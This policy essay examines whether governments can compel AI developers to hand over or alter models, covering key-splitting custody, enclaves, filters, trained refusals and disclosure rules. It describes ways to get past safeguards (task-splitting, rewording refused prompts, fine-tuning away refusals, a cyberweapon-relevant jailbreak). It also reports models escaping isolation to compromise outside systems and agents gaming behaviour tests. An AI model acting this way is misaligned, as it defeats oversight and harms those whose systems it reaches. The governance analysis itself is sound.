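- **Dangerous answers:** Instructions for a cyberattack might count as controlled technology. To justify a ban on all foreign use, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards couldn't block such answers.
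- **Any use from abroad:** Export controls haven't traditionally covered foreigners who use American software online. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend them to remote access.

The two sides also disagreed about the facts. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner had found a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) that could help someone make a working cyberweapon. He said Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the jailbreak was narrow and had revealed only a few minor vulnerabilities that the government already knew about.

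The same law could restrict dividing a key among countries. If the American government treats weights as a controlled export, it might argue that a developer needs a licence before giving shares of the decryption key to foreign custodians, such as the Swiss foundation and the Japanese bank in the 3-of-5 scheme.

The Commerce Department later relaxed the directive. Days before the directive arrived, Amodei had written that the government should be able to block models that outside assessors found unacceptably risky, with protection against arbitrary or political decisions. Executive Order 14409 led to a framework for reviewing frontier models. Officials can do much of a review by sending the model questions, without a copy of the weights. To find out what the model could do if it didn't refuse requests, they would need the weights or a version the developer had altered for them.

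### Limits in attested code

A developer could try to enforce limits on use through technical means, such as the enclave's program, so that obeying an order would take more than changing a contract or a customer's account. Suppose the program includes a filter that rejects requests to identify protesters. If a court ordered the developer to remove it, three of the five custodians would have to approve the altered program, as with any other new code.

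This would give the filter the same protection that the scheme gives the weights. It would also cover copies of the model that are already running, which a divided key alone would not.

The filter would still have to recognise what the ministry was doing. The ministry could first ask the model to list the events mentioned in each email, then use ordinary software to pick out the people going to a protest. No single request would mention identifying protesters. The ministry could also keep rewording a request the filter had rejected. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 63%.

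A cap on the number of requests is easier to write into code because the program doesn't have to judge their purpose. With a cap of 10,000 a day per account, the ministry would need 100 days to get through a million emails. But the developer could comply with an order to open 100 accounts, and the ministry would then need only one day. To prevent this, the custodians would have to approve every new account. They could manage that for a model with 50 vetted customers, but not for a public chatbot.

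A government could more easily defend in court an order to remove a filter than an order to retrain the model. The filter is separate software, so the model wouldn't change, and the government could describe the order as a change in the terms of service. The developer would have a particularly weak case against the order if it already supplied a version without the filter. Claude Gov, for example, lacked the commercial version's ability to intervene in real time.

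### Refusals trained into the model

The other way is to train the model to refuse certain requests. Those refusals are part of the weights, so they work wherever the model runs, without a separate filter. According to the D.C. Circuit, Anthropic has blocked Claude from helping to make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons, and also trains it to follow a written set of principles.

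Refusals of this kind have already hindered a government agency. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's work. No one acted with malice, but Anthropic might not have helped an agency that wanted the model for something the company opposed.

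The ministry could get around some refusals by disguising its purpose or finding a jailbreak. If it had the weights, it could remove many refusals by fine-tuning the model. Without the weights, it would have to order the developer to retrain the model. That demand has the weakest basis in the Defense Production Act and faces the strongest free-speech argument. If the only usable copies of the weights were in enclaves, the developer would also need an approved training program, and the custodians could refuse to approve one.

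Technical limits are a commercial risk for a developer that sells to the American government. Anthropic's case in California was stronger because its usage policy was only a contract and the company couldn't interfere with the deployed model, but in Washington the restrictions it had trained into Claude counted against it. While the Washington ruling stands, a developer that builds in limits to resist an order also gives the Pentagon a reason to exclude it from military work.

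Custodians also can't protect the refusals of future models. They can block retraining of the current model, but the developer decides how to train the next one before there are finished weights to lock away. A government could order the developer to leave the refusals out from the start.

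## Should developers be able to refuse their own government access?

A developer should be able to fight its government's demands in court and, with few exceptions, tell the public about them. The case for a developer making itself unable to comply is weaker. The best argument for it is that no small group should control a powerful model alone, but this also applies to a developer that nobody can overrule, so it supports dividing control among several public bodies more than leaving it with the company.

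### Refusing, being unable and telling people

Suppose a government demands the weights of a developer's best model. Under *legal refusal*, the developer refuses and goes to court. If it loses its final appeal, it hands over the weights or accepts the penalty. Under *technical inability*, the developer couldn't hand over the weights even if a judge ruled, correctly, that it should. *Public notice* means only that the developer may tell people about the demand, whether or not it obeys.

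People can support one of these without supporting the others. The digital rights group EFF, for example, defends legal refusal. It filed briefs supporting Anthropic, arguing that the Pentagon unconstitutionally punished the company for publicly refusing its demands. But EFF accepts that the risks of advanced AI may justify limited regulation if the rules are rational and evenhanded.

For encrypted messages, *Keys under doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015) goes further and opposes laws that make companies keep a way in for the police. Without such laws, companies would be free to build systems they can't open. The paper, by 15 computer scientists and security experts, doesn't object to lawful surveillance orders that respect human rights.

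### Unlawful orders and seizures of power

A would-be dictator needs soldiers, police and officials to cooperate, and some of them may refuse. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) warn that this safeguard weakens if AI agents do the work and obey whoever commands them. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar develop the same worry in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). A developer that can refuse its government access restores part of the safeguard, because the would-be dictator then also needs the developer's managers and engineers to cooperate.

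Courts can stop an unlawful order, but their ruling may come too late. If a government takes the weights in January and a judge rules in July that it had no right to them, the government has had six months to use them and may have hidden copies. The law could prevent this by suspending any order for weights until a court has ruled. That would give a developer most of the protection it would have if it were technically unable to comply, as long as the government obeys its courts.

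A developer's inability to hand over access matters more against a government that ignores its courts. Even then, soldiers in the data centre could force the staff to run the model, though they couldn't force custodians in other countries to release the key.

*AI-Enabled Coups* itself contains the best reply to this argument. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry about the heads of AI companies as well as heads of state. They describe models with secret loyalties, which serve one person while appearing to serve everyone, and small groups with exclusive access to the most capable systems. A developer beyond its government's control could become such a group. The fear of coups is therefore a reason to ensure that neither the president nor the chief executive can control the model alone.

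### From private messages to weights

Attackers can also use access built for governments. Abelson and colleagues cite a case from Greece, where unknown attackers used the wiretapping function of a Vodafone telephone switch to listen to 100 senior members of the government, including the prime minister, for ten months in 2004 and 2005. When the US National Security Agency (NSA) examined switches built for lawful wiretapping, it found security problems in every one submitted.

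Only some of the case that "Keys Under Doormats" makes against police access to encrypted data applies to model weights. The paper argues that such access would stop companies from deleting each message's key after use. A developer can't delete its weights after use, because it needs them as long as it serves the model. The paper also objects to the complexity of giving thousands of police agencies access to millions of apps. Only a few companies train frontier models, and they can already open the files, so a one-time order wouldn't require them to build a new means of access. A standing duty to stay able to export the weights, which a British notice might impose, would do more harm because it would rule out some of the strongest protections against theft.

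The warning about concentrated targets applies fully to model weights. Suppose a developer has a 2% chance of having its weights stolen in a year, and a government agency with its own copy has a 5% chance. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one copy is stolen is 1 − 0.98 × 0.95, or 6.9%. The agency might have better security than the developer, but a second copy would still add to the risk.

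The moral argument changes more than the technical one in moving from encryption to weights. Weakening a messaging service's encryption exposes the messages of millions of people, most of whom aren't suspected of anything. Handing over weights exposes one company's property, and courts often order companies to hand over property. The case for refusing therefore rests on what the government might do with the model, such as using it to read those people's messages. But the government could do that without a copy of the weights, by ordering the developer to run the model.

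Keeping foreign customers' trust is a better reason to protect their data than to stop the developer from exporting the model's weights. Abelson and colleagues ask whether German and French organisations would use a system that gave the American government access to their data when they could choose a local one. A German hospital using an American model has the same worry about its patients' records. Enclaves that hide the hospital's questions from the developer would help, even if the developer could still export the weights.

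The hospital might also worry about losing the service. The June 2026 directive on Anthropic's models took two of them offline worldwide for 18 days, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026). Securing the weights wouldn't have prevented the outage.

### Who should decide on national defence?

Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking a veto over military operations when the company kept its two limits on Claude's use. The principle behind his complaint is sound. A country's defence shouldn't depend on a chief executive's conscience, because voters can remove a government but not a company's directors.

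But calling Anthropic's position a "veto" went too far, because the Pentagon could buy from other developers, some of which had accepted its terms. The complaint would be much stronger if every developer refused, or if only one had a model the military needed. Even then, it would be more democratic for the legislature to decide after open debate than for one cabinet secretary to give the company a three-day ultimatum, as Hegseth did.

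A government may also need to inspect or stop a dangerous model. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how the company's models, running with reduced safeguards during internal cybersecurity tests, got past the controls meant to isolate them. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. That incident is a good reason not to leave safety entirely to the developer.

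A government can stop a model without having a copy of it, because a developer that can't export its weights can still switch off its servers. A shutdown would be harder if the model were divided among parties in several countries and some refused to stop running it. A developer that spreads control abroad should therefore make sure its own government can still halt the model.

Governments can also misuse the power to stop a model. EFF objects that the June controls covered only Anthropic's models, while other models with similar hacking abilities went through a voluntary scheme that let companies submit them for testing 30 days before release. It also notes that the controls kept security teams from using the best models to find and fix flaws. Rasser argues for options between doing nothing and shutting a model down.

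Another objection is that a developer the government cannot compel would itself hold unaccountable power. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, objects that companies decide for themselves which models are dangerous and how much protection is enough. But a developer that could not hand over its weights would still be subject to the law. A court could fine it, close its service or order it to run the model. The objection is stronger against a developer that also made itself unable to obey those orders.

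Developers also want their governments' protection. In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Just Security, 2026), Feldman, Xiao and Dagher argue that Washington must treat these companies' security as a national responsibility, not a private business decision. A company that relies on the state to vet its staff and warn it about foreign spies can hardly deny the state any say. But police protect banks without having keys to the vault. A government that helps guard the weights has a good claim to inspect the buildings, access logs and security software, but it doesn't need its own copy of the weights to do so.

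### Testing a model without copying it

Governments can examine a model while its weights stay on the developer's machines. OpenAI supports stronger public institutions to evaluate models before release. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* would put independent examiners inside AI companies, as American regulators do at major banks and nuclear plants. Federal agencies would define hazard levels for AI, modelled on those for nuclear sites and biological laboratories, and require stronger safeguards at each higher level.

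A dishonest developer could show the examiners a safer model than the one it sells. Attestation can help prevent this. If it includes a hash of the weights, the examiners can check that the servers answering customers run the model they tested.

Testing a model can turn into using it. To find out whether a model can discover flaws in common software, an examiner asks it to look for some, and it may find real ones that an intelligence agency could exploit. Examiners could use made-up software instead, but they would learn less about what the model can do in practice. A cap on the number of questions would at least stop an agency from running a million intercepted emails through the model under the pretense of testing it.

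Examiners from outside the intelligence agencies would have less reason to try this, but they may be hard to find, at least in the United States. VandeHei (2026) writes in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the NSA is the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the top models for dangerous abilities.

### Giving a court a share of the key

If a government did need the weights, shared public custody could make the decision depend on more than one branch of government. Suppose the developer, the defence ministry, a court, a parliamentary committee and a university each hold a share of the key, and any three can release the weights. The ministry can't release them alone, but if it can give orders to the developer and the university, it controls three shares and doesn't need the court or the committee to agree. To prevent this, the scheme would have to require the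 court's share for any release.

With that change, public bodies could release the weights over the developer's objection, but neither the company nor the ministry could release them alone. This addresses the complaint about a corporate veto better than making the developer technically unable to comply, and it still guards against an abusive minister.

A court that helped to release the weights might later have to decide whether the release was legal, so a different court should hear that case. The scheme fails if one faction controls the ministry, the parliament and the courts. Foreign custodians would protect against that, but they could also block a legitimate release.

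The Clipper Chip, an encryption device the American government proposed in the 1990s, shows why the choice of custodians matters. The plan split each chip's key between two agencies, the standards body NIST and the Treasury, but both belonged to the executive branch. The government gave up its wider push for such schemes in 2000, under pressure from industry and some allies.

Divided custody suits weights better than messages because access to weights is less urgent. Abelson and colleagues write that security engineers would normally keep keys this valuable offline or split them among several holders, but the police wanted access too quickly for either. Police looking for a kidnapped child may need a message within the hour. A government will rarely need its own copy of a model that quickly, since it can order the developer to run or stop the model in the meantime.

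### Publishing the orders

Police often keep surveillance orders secret to avoid warning a suspect. An order for weights has no suspect to warn, because the developer already knows about it. The government might want to hide its new abilities from foreign rivals, but that is a reason to withhold the order's details, not its existence. The British tribunal made a similar distinction when it confirmed that Apple's notice existed without revealing its contents.

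A reasonable rule would require the developer to tell a legislative committee about a government demand for access within days, and the public within about six months. The public notice could name the agency, the law it used and whether it wanted to obtain the weights, change the model or use it. Publication wouldn't stop a developer from obeying, and it might come too late to prevent harm. But it would let voters and legislators object, while placing little burden on a government acting lawfully.

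American practice is far from this. Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions* that, as of October 2026, the government still hadn't published its framework for reviewing frontier models. Outsiders didn't know which models it covered or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with other governments.

### The request to pause cryptography research

A rule about publishing government orders does not cover informal requests. On 3 December 2026, the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. Faisal (2026) wrote in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* that any further work was to go to a small team coordinating with the agency. VandeHei wrote that private talks between the administration and the developers had begun in the summer, that Google had also reported progress, and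 that it was unclear whether every company had paused.

Two days after the newspaper's report, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet. They said they had told the government promptly and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They had also restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods.

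The statement doesn't mention a request to pause, but it cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries, which sounds like an argument against a pause. On 8 December, the NSA disputed the reports and said it wasn't slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

The public therefore doesn't know exactly what the NSA asked for, which companies agreed, or what would have happened to one that refused. There was no public order for a judge to review. The companies may have been free to say no, but the same government had blacklisted Anthropic earlier that year for refusing the Pentagon. EFF had warned that the government, through those sanctions, was telling companies to follow its wishes or face similar consequences.

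The NSA may still have been right to ask. Security researchers often keep a flaw secret until people can protect themselves, and officials feared that China might steal the work. Both companies support the government's call to move to newer encryption without these weaknesses and plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. VandeHei calls the cooperation "smart, proactive thinking".

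He also reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, which he likens to a secret regulatory regime. That secrecy is harder to defend, because the rules for approving models don't need to stay secret the way a flaw might until engineers fix it.

Enclaves and divided keys don't protect against a request like this, because they limit who can copy the weights and the request concerned what the researchers studied. A disclosure law could cover it by requiring agencies to put such requests in writing and companies to report them to a legislative committee. Officials could still hint at what they wanted in conversation, but a company that felt threatened would have somewhere to report it.

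### Models trained to refuse illegal orders

A government could require the model to refuse, instead of relying on the developer to do so. O'Keefe and colleagues propose "law-following AI" for high-stakes work, especially in government. They contrast it with an "AI henchman", which obeys the law only when breaking it would probably harm its boss more than help. A law-following agent would refuse an illegal order even if nobody was likely to find out.

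O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a prisoner who needs medicine every day for a month to avoid permanent damage to his eyesight. He insults a guard, and the warden forges a doctor's note to stop the medicine. The prisoner can sue a human warden, and the state will probably pay the damages. If an AI agent ran the prison and did the same thing, he might have no one to sue, because the agent isn't a legal person, it deceived the medical staff, and the state may be immune. O'Keefe and colleagues would therefore bar agents from such jobs unless their developers could show that the agents rigorously followed the law.

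The proposal is more democratic than a company's usage policy, because its limits come from laws that legislators passed. But it wouldn't have settled Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which was partly about surveillance that existing law didn't address. A law-following model would have carried out any such surveillance that was legal.

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) raises the same problem more generally: an action that is harmless when a person does it may be harmful at an AI system's speed and scale. A police officer who reads a few strangers' public posts learns little, but a model could read everyone's and compile a file on each person.

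The model would also have to know what the law requires. Federal judges disagreed about whether the government could designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, so a model could hardly be certain. Refusing only clearly illegal orders would be more realistic, but officials could lie about the facts. A ministry that wanted to find protesters could attach a forged warrant, just as the warden forged a doctor's note.

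Training may not work reliably either. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) calls it an open question whether researchers can make AI agents treat the law as a duty, and notes that agents tend to find shortcuts through tests of their behaviour. A model could pass every test for obeying the law and still look for loopholes once in use.

A law against removing these refusals by fine-tuning would help only if someone outside the executive could enforce it. A court that held a required share of the key could enforce it by refusing to release the weights or to approve a program that retrained them.
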